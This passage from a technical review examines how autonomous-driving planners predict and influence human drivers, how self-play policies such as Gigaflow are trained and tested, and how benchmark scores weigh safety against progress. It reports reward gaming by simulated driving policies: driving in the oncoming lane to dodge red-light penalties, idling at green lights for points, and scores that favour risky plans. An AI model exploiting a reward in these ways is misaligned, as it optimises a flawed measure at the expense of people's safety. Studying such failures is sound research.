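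To estimate the angle, the car computes the path that each candidate value would produce and compares it with what the driver does. It then plans all the drivers' paths together by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of paths from which no driver would gain by changing only their own. Finding one by updating each driver's path in turn could take too long, so Schwarting and colleagues combine all the drivers' problems into a single optimisation, which finds a local solution. When there are two equilibria, as in the merging game, the optimisation may find the one in which the ego vehicle goes first while the human driver expects the other.

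They tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes, modelling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the mean squared error in position by 5%. Giving each driver the fixed angle that fitted best brought the reduction to 18%, and letting the angle change during the merge brought it to 25%. A 25% reduction in squared error means that the typical error in metres fell by about 13%. The drivers' rewards came from the same set of recordings, so predictions on another road could be worse.

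Merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. The estimates for individual drivers were less stable than the word "orientation" suggests. In one merge, the driver behind looked egoistic at two seconds and left no room, looked prosocial at five seconds while dropping back, and looked egoistic again once the other car was in. Since a personality does not change twice in ten seconds, the angle probably reflects something closer to the driver's intention at that moment to let this particular car in or not.

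Timing also limits its use. In a simulated merge, the car's estimate of another driver's angle was poor until the two began to compete for the same space, then moved quickly to the true value of 80°. The car therefore has to start merging before it can tell whether the driver will let it in.

In another simulation, a car waited to turn left across oncoming traffic. It correctly predicted that two egoistic drivers would not yield, and it turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. The researchers had set the drivers' angles, so the simulation shows that the planner can use this information, but not how often a car would meet an altruistic driver.

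### Courtesy as a term in the objective

A planner that predicts well who will give way can take advantage of everyone who does. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that as planners got better at modelling people's responses, their cars went from too timid to too aggressive and began to cut people off. They blame the objective, which counted only the car's own interests, and add a term for the inconvenience it causes:

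$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

$C_H$ is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what it would have been otherwise. The car gets a penalty for raising the driver's cost but no bonus for lowering it. If a merge raises the driver's cost from 2 to 5 and the weight $\lambda_c$ is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, so the car merges only if merging lowers its own cost by more than 1.5.

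Sun and colleagues try three definitions of "otherwise", the baseline for measuring how much the car inconveniences a human driver. In the first, the car is not on the road. In the second, it does everything it can to help the driver. In the third, it carries on as before. For a lane change, all three give the same result, because the driver would have continued undisturbed. They give different results when a human driver wants to turn right into the car's path. Under the third definition, the car would have driven straight through and the driver would have had to wait, so the car causes no extra inconvenience by going first. Under the other two, it slows down and lets the driver turn. The definition therefore determines who has right of way, which is more a question for traffic law than for an optimiser.

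In the simulations, a car with no courtesy term merged just ahead of the human driver, who had to brake. As $\lambda_c$ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could keep their speed. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. Sun and colleagues also fitted the term to recorded human driving. Including it brought the predicted paths significantly closer to the real ones, so people seem to drive with some courtesy.

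But in dense traffic every merge inconveniences somebody, so a large enough courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ brings back the freezing problem. For example, if merging benefits the car by 2 and inconveniences others by at least 3, the car never leaves the ramp when $\lambda_c$ is above 0.67.

Both drivers may do better when the automated car balances its own reward with the other driver's. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) reports a test in which 21 people drove on a simulated two-lane highway while an automated car in the other lane tried to swap places with them. The researchers varied how selfish the car was in six steps, and both vehicles merged faster when it balanced the two rewards. The task favours balance because both drivers wanted to change lanes and each needed the other's cooperation, whereas on an ordinary ramp the driver in the main lane has nothing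 to gain from the merge.

### Learning to merge by trial and error

With reinforcement learning, a policy can learn what makes drivers yield without solving a game. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy in dense simulated traffic. The policy learned to edge into the target lane repeatedly until it found a safe place, and it outperformed two conventional planners. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) gave a policy a belief about how cooperative each driver was, and the policy got stuck less often than planners that searched ahead. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to keep a robot moving among pedestrians, on the grounds that a policy trained among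 others learns to coordinate without an explicit model of coordination.

The way simulated drivers yield affects what such a policy learns. Plain IDM drivers make no room for a signalling car but always brake once it has moved in, so a policy trained with them will learn to cut in.

Designers can add drivers who refuse to yield to the simulation, but the share they choose affects whether the policy learns to push or wait. In the merging game, pushing gains about 2 points per encounter if 1% of the simulated drivers never yield, so the policy learns to push. At 5%, pushing loses about 2 points and the policy learns to wait. Nobody has measured that share on real ramps, and it would differ between cities and probably between times of day.

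More recent tests, such as those by Yan and colleagues with forced lane changes, measure how well a car copes with pushy drivers. They don't show whether the car can get a reluctant driver to make room, or how long it would wait.

### Would this driver brake for this car?

Recordings of real merges seem to offer a solution. A predictor trained on them could take the ego vehicle's planned path as an input and forecast how the driver behind will respond, which is called conditional prediction. If nearly all the drivers in the recordings braked when someone merged in front of them, the predictor will forecast that this driver will brake too.

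The trouble is that human drivers choose whom to merge in front of. Suppose that of 1,000 drivers, 800 would brake for a merging car and 200 would not. People are good at reading the signs, so they merge ahead of 400 of the willing drivers and only 4 of the unwilling ones. In the recordings, 400 of 404 drivers braked, or 99%. A car that merges in front of drivers without reading the same signs will find that 80% brake. Let $w$ stand for whether a driver is willing. The recordings give

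$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{merge}) = \sum_w P(\text{brake} \mid \text{merge}, w)\, P(w \mid \text{merge}),$$

while the car needs to know what happens if it merges for reasons of its own, which statisticians write with a "do":

$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{merge})) = \sum_w P(\text{brake} \mid \text{merge}, w)\, P(w).$$

Only the last factor differs. In the merging game, pushing in would gain 2 points on average if the other driver had a 99% chance of yielding, but at the true chance of 80% it loses 16.8 points on average.

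The network in effect uses the car's own plan to merge as evidence that the driver behind is making room, because cars in its data merge when there is room. It could then predict a gap in any traffic just because the car plans to merge. Some of the recorded braking may also have been unrelated to the merge, because people in congestion brake for the queue ahead.

Trautman warned that a robot moving among pedestrians assumes everyone will give way to it if it conditions its forecast of the crowd on its own path. He thought this would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. Joint prediction is better because it gives the robot no such priority, but it can still lead the robot to expect others to yield. The robot picks the most probable combination of its own path and everyone else's, and if a model has learned mostly from successful merges, that combination will include a driver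 who yields. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the prediction describing people correctly, which it presumably does not.

Predicting step by step, as Waymo's MotionLM does, removes one part of the error. A simulated driver can then respond only to movements that have already happened, so it cannot make room for a merge that the car has planned but not begun. However, the model still learns how strongly drivers respond from recorded merges, which have the same selection bias. Adding the signals people use, such as slowing slightly early or waving, would help to the extent that the sensors can detect them. Even then, the recordings show how people treat other human drivers, and people may treat a car they recognise as automated quite differently, especially if they have learned that it always stops.

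The most direct remedy is for the car to probe first and merge only if the other driver slows down. Suppose that 90% of willing drivers visibly slow down in response to the probe, and that 2% of unwilling drivers slow down for some other reason. Then 99.4% of the drivers who slow down are willing. The car merges on about 72% of its attempts, and if backing out scores 0, an attempt is worth 1.8 points on average. This works because the car moves before the other driver responds, so the selection in the recordings no longer matters.

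### Is it fair to push?

The argument for assertive merging is that a car that only takes gaps that are already open will stop at the end of the ramp, hold up everyone behind it, and then have to join the traffic from a standstill. Human drivers also seem to expect some pushing, since the merging drivers on Highway 101 were the more competitive ones. Sadigh describes cars that plan to influence people as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Schwarting and colleagues add that hesitant cars confuse people. They cite a 2018 analysis in which human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of its crashes in California. That figure is weak support without the share for human-driven cars on the same streets.

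The objection is that the car saves time by making someone else brake, which also delays the cars behind. The driver who brakes did not agree to this, gains nothing from it and shares the damage if the cars collide. A selfish reward function leaves out that driver's losses. In the merging game, a planner with such a reward chooses to push in rather than wait as long as fewer than 2% of drivers fail to respond. If 0.1% of drivers failed to respond, a fleet that made 10,000 such merges a day would have ten collisions a day, and every one of those merges would still count as a good decision under its reward function.

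This objection is much stronger at high speed. Suppose the ego vehicle moves in 8 metres ahead of a driver who is looking away and takes 1.5 seconds to react. In a slow queue, with the ego vehicle at 10 m/s and the driver at 12 m/s, the gap shrinks to 5 metres before the driver reacts, and braking at 0.4 m/s² is then enough to avoid a collision. On a fast road, with the vehicles at 25 and 30 m/s, only half a metre is left, and the driver would have to brake at 25 m/s², about three times what a car can do. Merging into a slow queue therefore delays other drivers slightly and leaves even an inattentive one able to recover, while at highway speed their safety depends on their paying attention at that moment.

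A planner can account for this by limiting how hard it may make a late-reacting driver brake, and by giving that driver's delay an openly chosen weight. Sun and colleagues suggest that this weight could be higher than the one courteous human drivers ordinarily give, particularly when the car has no passengers. When it does have passengers, the company that sets the weight is trading its customers' time against that of strangers, who, unlike the customers, can't switch to a competitor.

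## Can a policy learn to drive among people by practising against copies of itself?

When a policy learns to merge in a simulator, someone usually has to decide beforehand how often the other drivers yield. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars, so nobody has to make that decision, and the traffic changes as the policy learns. At first every car moves at random and crashes. Once the copies can stay on the road, each has to cope with others that can do the same, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises.

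Training against copies of itself has made AI superhuman at chess and Go, where a player only has to beat the opponent. Drivers have to agree on who goes first, and copies of one policy may settle on a rule that people do not use. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

### How Gigaflow trains

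In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a policy over 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The computing cost less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km.

The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a variant of one of eight town maps. Every road user has a destination and up to three waypoints. Every 0.3 seconds, it picks one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. A single network with three million parameters makes these choices for all of them, from trucks to pedestrians.

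Most of this driving is uneventful, so the policy can learn little from it. A second network predicts how well each situation will turn out, and the program discards the steps where the result was close to the prediction. That removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed. In shorter test runs, a policy trained without this filter also stopped improving at a lower level of performance.

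Each road user gets a reward of 1 for every waypoint or destination it reaches, minus penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving, among other terms. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for every road user. The collision penalty is $\alpha + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the speed in m/s and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash therefore subtracts 1 point from the most reckless car and 4 from the most careful. Some cars run red lights whenever it saves time, since the penalty for doing so can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a few drive against the traffic.

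Each car receives its own weights as an input, but not those of other cars. It can observe the positions, headings, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their destinations or accelerations. A car about to run a red light therefore looks the same as one about to brake until their speeds differ. To make traffic even less predictable, up to 5% of the cars sometimes can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% occasionally brake hard for no reason.

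Training thus exposes the policy to the uncertainty about intentions and driver types that a POMDP planner handles with a belief. But the Gigaflow policy has no memory, so it can't build up a belief about a particular driver. Instead, it learns something closer to a general allowance for varied drivers. For example, it can learn to leave room for a car approaching a red light at high speed, which may not stop, but it can't take into account that the car's driver refused to yield five seconds ago.

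### How well it drives, and among whom

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks that weigh safety and progress differently. CARLA is a simulator with scripted traffic, while nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes recorded on real roads.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best earlier method | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Score out of 100 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CARLA, three sets of routes | Score out of 100 | 90, 92, 83 | 93, 99, 92 |
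| Waymax | Scenes with a collision (%) | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The policy had never trained on the recordings behind nuPlan and Waymax, which makes its results on those benchmarks more impressive. CARLA's roads were less new to the policy, because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's.

The paper's abstract misleadingly describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers". In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles start where real vehicles were, but versions of the IDM then control them. The pedestrians in nuPlan follow recorded human movements but do not react to the car.

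The researchers examined every collision in the two benchmarks based on recordings. In nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or a faulty starting position, such as another road user appearing inside the car's outline. In four, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attribute 104 to IDM vehicles, some of which swerved straight into the car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision. They judged that the other five were avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing their own system, but they published videos of the failures so that others could check.

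The policy was at fault in five collisions across 44,097 eight-second scenes, or about one per 20 hours of driving. In a separate test among copies of itself, it averaged 17.5 years of driving, or 3 million km, between incidents of any kind, which is nearly 8,000 times as long. The two tests had different roads, sensor noise and traffic. In the second, every car had the same driving habits and used the most careful collision setting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare the 3 million km with the 829,000 km that Americans drive per police-reported crash. Those Americans were driving among other people, so the comparison doesn't show that the policy would be safer than they are under the same conditions.

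In another test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway, and the copies had to merge into it. Early in training, only the cars on the right got through. After about 3 million km, cars from the far-left lane sometimes merged, and after 90 million km every car got through without incident. The policy had learned to resolve the standoff in which every car waits for the others. But the copies learned this together, and a human driver in the open lane might not make room when a copy would.

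### What broke in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, aiming to eventually use the policy in a real car. They built on Gigaflow's published methods but used different software and trained on a detailed map of their own city. Their August 2026 paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describes two networks. The table compares the one that crashed less, a transformer, with Gigaflow.

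| | Tartu transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, including the value estimate | 0.6 million | 6 million |
| Simulated driving | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA scores on the three sets of routes | 29, 17, 23 | 93, 99, 92 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision (%) | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The low scores don't refute Gigaflow's results, because the differences in size, training and maps are too large. In CARLA, the car hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points for breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes.

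The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the researchers' own simulator does not. In the other 16%, the car avoided the simulator's penalty by using the oncoming lane, as described earlier. This worked because the simulator represented each red light as a line across the incoming lane and penalised cars only for touching it. Gigaflow seems to have used much the same representation, but its policy ran very few red lights. The Tartu researchers have no explanation for the difference.

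Stop lines had almost no effect on which car went first. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one test. Nothing in the reward referred to stop lines, so training gave the copies no incentive to use them, and they settled who went first in some other way.

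Two copies can safely follow such a convention, but a human on the main road expects a car on the side road to wait. In the previous section's merging game, a driver with priority should go ahead only if the chance that the other driver pushes in is below 3%. If the Tartu policy treated human drivers as it treats its copies, it would go first from the side road in more than half of such encounters.

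The policy also relied on other drivers to sort out conflicts. On some CARLA routes, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time, but neither then backed up, so the policy's car stayed blocked. It stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk, and in 15% of tests where pedestrians were already crossing, it drove across in front of them.

At the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car whose collision weight was in the lowest tenth of the range, though random pairing would put such a car in only 19% of encounters. The other car's weight made little difference, so even a careful policy could do little to avoid colliding with a reckless one.

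### Why the cars rush

If a car is rewarded on arrival, discounting encourages it to hurry. The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor and the length of a step. In the policy of Cornelisse and colleagues, a reward loses almost 10% of its value for each second of delay. In Gigaflow, it loses 0.1% every 0.3 seconds, or about 0.3% per second.

Suppose a car is about to reach its goal when another car crosses its path, and giving way would take two seconds. With the stronger discount, arriving after the wait is worth 0.82 instead of 1. A crash scores −1, so if pushing ahead leads to a crash with probability $p$, its expected score is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. Pushing ahead therefore scores better than waiting if $p$ is below 9%. In Gigaflow, the wait reduces the reward only to 0.993, and for the most careful car a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4. Pushing ahead then scores better only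 if $p$ is below 0.13%.

Gigaflow discounts future rewards only weakly, but the discount still matters during a long wait. Suppose a car at a red light has waypoints worth 3 points ahead of it. A 10-second wait reduces their value by 0.10 points, and a 60-second wait by 0.54. Each car's penalty for running the light is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so if the crossing is clear, about 10% of cars would gain by running a 10-second light and 54% by running a 60-second one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training for this reason. The policy still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks, probably because it has no memory, so its decisions cannot depend on how long it has already waited.

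### Adding half an hour of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published a way to steer self-play towards human habits, which they call "spiced" self-play. They first train a network, the anchor, to imitate the drivers in 200 recordings of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in total. Then they train the policy by self-play from scratch, with an extra term in the loss that the training minimises:

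$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, E_o\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss. The second measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ departs from the anchor $\tau$, averaged over the situations $o$ the policy gets into. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

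Suppose a car approaches from the side, and the anchor slows down with a probability of 70% and otherwise holds its speed. If the policy slows down 5% of the time, the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.95) = 1.50$, which adds 0.11 to the loss. If it slows down half the time, the divergence is 0.08, which adds 0.006. The policy can therefore depart from human habits where the reward is large enough, but it incurs a larger penalty if it almost never does something that people often do.

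The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at-fault if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions (%) | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| All collisions (%) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Left the road (%) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
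| Reached the goal with neither (%) | 96.7 | 96.8 | 97.3 |

At-fault collisions fell by about two-thirds, but other collisions rose from 0.6% to 1.3% with 30 minutes of human data. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because a recorded car will drive into the back of a slower ego vehicle without braking. The ego vehicle also left the road about twice as often, so the share of scenes it completed without colliding or leaving the road hardly changed.

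The remaining collisions were much milder, though. The car's speed changed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), enough to make serious injury considerably more likely, in 23.3% of the at-fault collisions without human data and 2.0% of those with it. The published percentages for the second group fit a total of 51 collisions, so 2.0% is probably a single crash.

The anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, so the policy must have learned most of its skill from self-play. For comparison, an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%. When that model controlled every car in a scene, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 0.2% for the policy with 30 minutes of human data.

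The anchor also slowed the car, from 38 steps per trip to the 64 mentioned earlier. The car's average distance ahead of or behind the recorded human along the route fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. Both policies had the same strong discount, and a weaker discount might also have made the car less hasty, so it isn't clear how much of the safety gain came from human habits themselves and how much from driving more slowly.

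In the 200 test scenes where the car's path crossed those of others most often, policies with at least 30 minutes of human data had at-fault rates of 2.1% to 2.8%, compared with 4.9% for the policy with none. Human data helped less when IDM drivers replaced the recorded ones in these scenes. The rates were then 2.2% to 3.6% with human data and 3.8% without. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the training scenes, which also come from nine-second recordings, contain too few difficult encounters. With the same 30 minutes of human data, increasing the number of different scenes used in self-play from 10 to 50,000 reduced the at-fault rate in ordinary scenes from 14% to 0.7%.

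### A stronger anchor, or no anchor at all

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) earlier anchored self-play to a much better imitation model, trained on a large set of recordings. This model observes the whole scene, while each car in training observes only what is near it. *SPACER* also reverses the divergence to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, which is largest when the policy often does something that people rarely do.

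Their main measure is a realism score from 0 to 1, which compares the speeds, distances and positions of simulated road users with those of recorded ones. Plain self-play scored 0.710, the anchored policy 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. These differences are small, but the scale's useful range is also narrow. On a 2023 version of the test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that a simulation in which nobody moved scored 0.50 and the recorded drives scored 0.72. Gigaflow scored 0.62 and was least realistic in its speeds.

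The anchor didn't have to be very good here either. With a reference model that scored only 0.64, the policy still reached 0.73. With an anchor, Chang and colleagues could also drop the reward for reaching a goal, and the driving was no less realistic. That removes the main incentive to rush, because arriving early no longer brings a reward sooner.

The realism score also has faults. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, and the score fell because the simulated car drove straight on, which was legal. If sensor noise makes two recorded cars appear to collide, a simulation that repeats the collision scores higher than one that avoids it. The policy also has a different purpose from spiced self-play, because Chang and colleagues want realistic traffic for testing other driving systems more than a policy for the ego vehicle.

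Another way to keep copies from depending on each other is to train them among road users that do not share their conventions. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses real maps but no human demonstrations. Besides copies of the policy, its simulated streets contain assertive and cautious IDM drivers, cars controlled by a conventional planner, jaywalkers, crashed vehicles and construction zones.

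On nuPlan, TerraZero scored 94.2 against Gigaflow's 93.8. It did slightly better on at-fault collisions and slightly worse on progress, so the two policies may just balance avoiding collisions against making progress differently. nuPlan's other vehicles are IDM drivers too, so a policy that has practised with IDM drivers may also have an advantage there that it would lose among people.

*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the car maker Xiaomi, offers a more direct test of whether self-play helps. Its policy normally trains among IDM drivers and replayed road users, and self-play is an option in which the policy also controls some of the other vehicles. Switching it on helped only slightly on nuPlan. The Xiaomi team attributes this to the benchmark, arguing that IDM traffic does not reward natural interaction. That is plausible, but the result is also consistent with self-play adding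 little.

DriveZero's reward gives the car less reason to hurry than a single reward for arriving would. At every step, the car earns up to 1/110 of a point for driving safely, legally and comfortably. It also gets a one-time bonus for reaching its goal, but the episode then continues, so the car can keep earning the other rewards if it arrives early. A second network, which takes only camera images as input, then learns to reproduce the driving of the network trained with this reward.

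### What simulated drivers can show about real ones

All these tests use stand-ins for people, and each kind of stand-in leaves out something different:

| Other drivers | What they share with people | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Real human paths and speeds | Any reaction to the ego vehicle |
| IDM drivers | Braking for a car ahead | Confusion, inattention and a choice about whom to let in |
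| Copies of the policy | Reactions to everything the ego vehicle does | Human conventions |

Replays are useful for checking whether a policy forces its way into space that a person was going to use, but they may make a policy that relies on cooperation look more dangerous than it is. A policy trained on replays can also adapt too closely to drivers who never react, as happened when Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic. The at-fault rate in replay fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than with spiced self-play, but it was 0.8–1.2% when every car ran the same policy.

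IDM drivers have the opposite fault, because they always brake and so make a pushy policy look safer than it is. Doing well with all three kinds of stand-in is better evidence than doing well with one, since the policy can't then rely on a weakness that only one kind has. It still wouldn't show how people respond to a car whose habits they don't know.

Better stand-ins for human drivers would help, but it is hard to tell which ones are better. Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners in traffic made up of their anchored cars. The planners' scores agreed less with their scores in replayed traffic than they did when the imitation model controlled the other cars. The researchers take this as a sign that their cars react more realistically, but unrealistic reactions could also lower the agreement. Only a comparison with real encounters could show which explanation is right.

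The Gigaflow results come entirely from simulation, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well theirs would transfer to the road. The Tartu researchers consider their collision rates too high for real traffic. Their policy also assumes that it observes every nearby vehicle perfectly, whereas a real car's view is partly blocked and its detections contain errors. Xiaomi has gone further and, according to *DriveZero*, uses the self-play configuration for real-world deployment. Its reason is that replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond to the car as real drivers do. To find out whether practising against copies prepares a car any better for those drivers, Xiaomi would have to drive versions trained with and without self-play on the same roads and count how often each one crashes and how often it makes other drivers brake hard.

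## How do simulated tests weigh safety against progress?

Few research groups can compare policies on real roads, so most rank them by their scores in simulated benchmarks. A benchmark score usually combines safety and progress in one formula, which determines how much progress makes up for a given loss of safety, as a reward function does. Researchers rarely state this tradeoff, but readers can calculate it from the formula with simple arithmetic.

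### What the formulas contain

The benchmark NAVSIM uses short scenes from recorded city driving. In the original version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, a policy receives up to 1.5 seconds of recent sensor data and plans the next four seconds once, with no chance to revise the plan. A simulated car follows the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

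$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

The first two factors can lower the whole score or reduce it to 0. $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the road. The rest of the score is a weighted average of $EP$, $TTC$ and $C$. $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed achieves in the same scene. $TTC$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold throughout, and $C$ is 1 if the ride stays comfortable.

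*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar score for nuPlan, where the policy can revise its plan as the scene unfolds. It compares the car's progress with that of the human who drove the recorded route.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version of NAVSIM, which has more gates and a second stage in which the policy plans from computer-generated views of places where the car might be after four seconds. The final score is the first-stage score times a weighted average of the second-stage scores, with the most weight on the starting points nearest the end of the first plan. The score ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

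| Benchmark | Multiplied | Averaged, with weights | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, original | At-fault collisions, staying on the road | Progress 5, time to collision 5, comfort 2 | Traffic lights, stop signs |
| nuPlan | At-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, minimum progress | Progress 5, time to collision 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 | Traffic lights, stop signs |
| NAVSIM, current | At-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, traffic lights | Progress 5, time to collision 5, lane keeping 2, two comfort measures 2 each | Speed limits, stop signs |
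| CARLA | Share of the route completed, a penalty for infractions | Nothing | Speeding, comfort |

The CARLA row follows *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which describes CARLA's driving score as route completion multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, adds a success rate. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a run succeeds only if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation.

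Two other popular simulators have no official combined score. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports collisions, driving off the road, progress and several other measures separately. Highway-env, a small simulator, provides a training reward based mainly on speed and collisions, but each study chooses its own test measures.

### How much risk the scores accept

Suppose a policy in the original NAVSIM can choose between two plans. The careful plan makes 60% progress and gets full marks on everything else, so it scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83. The bold plan makes full progress and scores 1, or 0 if it causes a collision. If the probability of a collision is $p$, its expected score is $1-p$. A policy that maximises the expected score prefers the bold plan whenever $p$ is below 17%. In nuPlan and the current NAVSIM the limit is 12.5%, because progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 instead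 of 5 out of 12.

The time-to-collision term lowers these limits, because a plan that sometimes causes a collision will probably cause near misses too. In the original NAVSIM, a near miss subtracts 5/12 of a point. If the bold plan has three near misses for every collision, it is worth choosing only when $p$ is below 7.4%, which is still an enormous risk for four seconds of driving.

Some planners maximise these scores. *DriveFuture* (2026) explains that PDM-Closed generates candidate plans and picks the one with the highest score. The winner of the first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, trained a network to predict the parts of the score for each candidate plan and used those predictions to choose a plan.

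Knox and colleagues test reward functions by comparing a crash with a parked car, and the same test works on benchmark scores. In the original NAVSIM, a car that starts at rest and stays there normally scores 7/12, or 0.58, and a car that hits another road user scores 0, so staying parked correctly scores higher than crashing. In nuPlan, both score 0 if the human driver moved on, because making too little progress also reduces the score to 0. A nuPlan policy stuck behind an obstacle therefore can't lower its score by risking a collision. In CARLA, a parked car scores 0, while a car that hits something and drives on keeps part of its score.

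A policy trained on such a score picks up the score's tolerance for risk. Jaeger and colleagues based their reward on CARLA's score. The car earns up to one point for each percent of the route, and a collision subtracts one point and ends the episode. Suppose a car with 20% of its route left will stay blocked unless it forces its way through. Ignoring discounting, doing so has a positive expected reward at any crash probability below 20/21, or about 95%. The reward still improves on an older one with many separate terms, under which some policies learned to wait at green lights because they earned points for standing still at red ones.

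### Why cautious policies still do well

Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving. This is compatible with a 12.5% risk limit, which is lenient only by the standards of real traffic. In the first stage of the current NAVSIM, one extra percentage point of at-fault collisions lowers the score of a policy that otherwise gets full marks as much as losing 3.2 points of progress would. Many current policies fail the gates so often that they can gain more by driving carefully than by driving faster.

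The March 2026 leaderboard reported by Cao and colleagues shows this on deliberately difficult scenes. Each pair of figures below gives the first-stage and second-stage results, out of 100.

| Policy | Progress | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | 84.4 / 89.5 | 96.5 / 79.8 | 86.6 / 75.5 | 31.9 |
| RAP | 83.8 / 86.8 | 97.1 / 83.2 | 94.4 / 83.8 | 39.6 |
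| ZTRS | 66.6 / 63.5 | 98.8 / 91.1 | 97.5 / 90.4 | 48.1 |
| SimScale | 69.6 / 75.8 | 99.5 / 94.5 | 99.1 / 94.2 | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 75.4 / 75.7 | 99.1 / 92.3 | 98.2 / 91.6 | 54.5 |

RAP makes more progress than DrivoR but scores 15 points lower, mostly because it fails the gates more often. However, a policy that makes less progress is not always safer. ZTRS makes the least progress of the five and is still less safe than SimScale.

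PDM-Closed has the highest score in the table, 56.6, but the comparison favours it. It receives the true positions of all road users instead of camera images, and its progress is 100 by definition because the benchmark measures progress relative to PDM-Closed. In the original NAVSIM, human drivers score 94.8 instead of 100, almost entirely because they make only 87.5% as much progress as PDM-Closed.

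### Red lights can reverse a ranking

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light in CARLA carries nearly the same penalty as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, running a red light carries no penalty and can raise the score, because the car avoids a hard stop and covers more ground.

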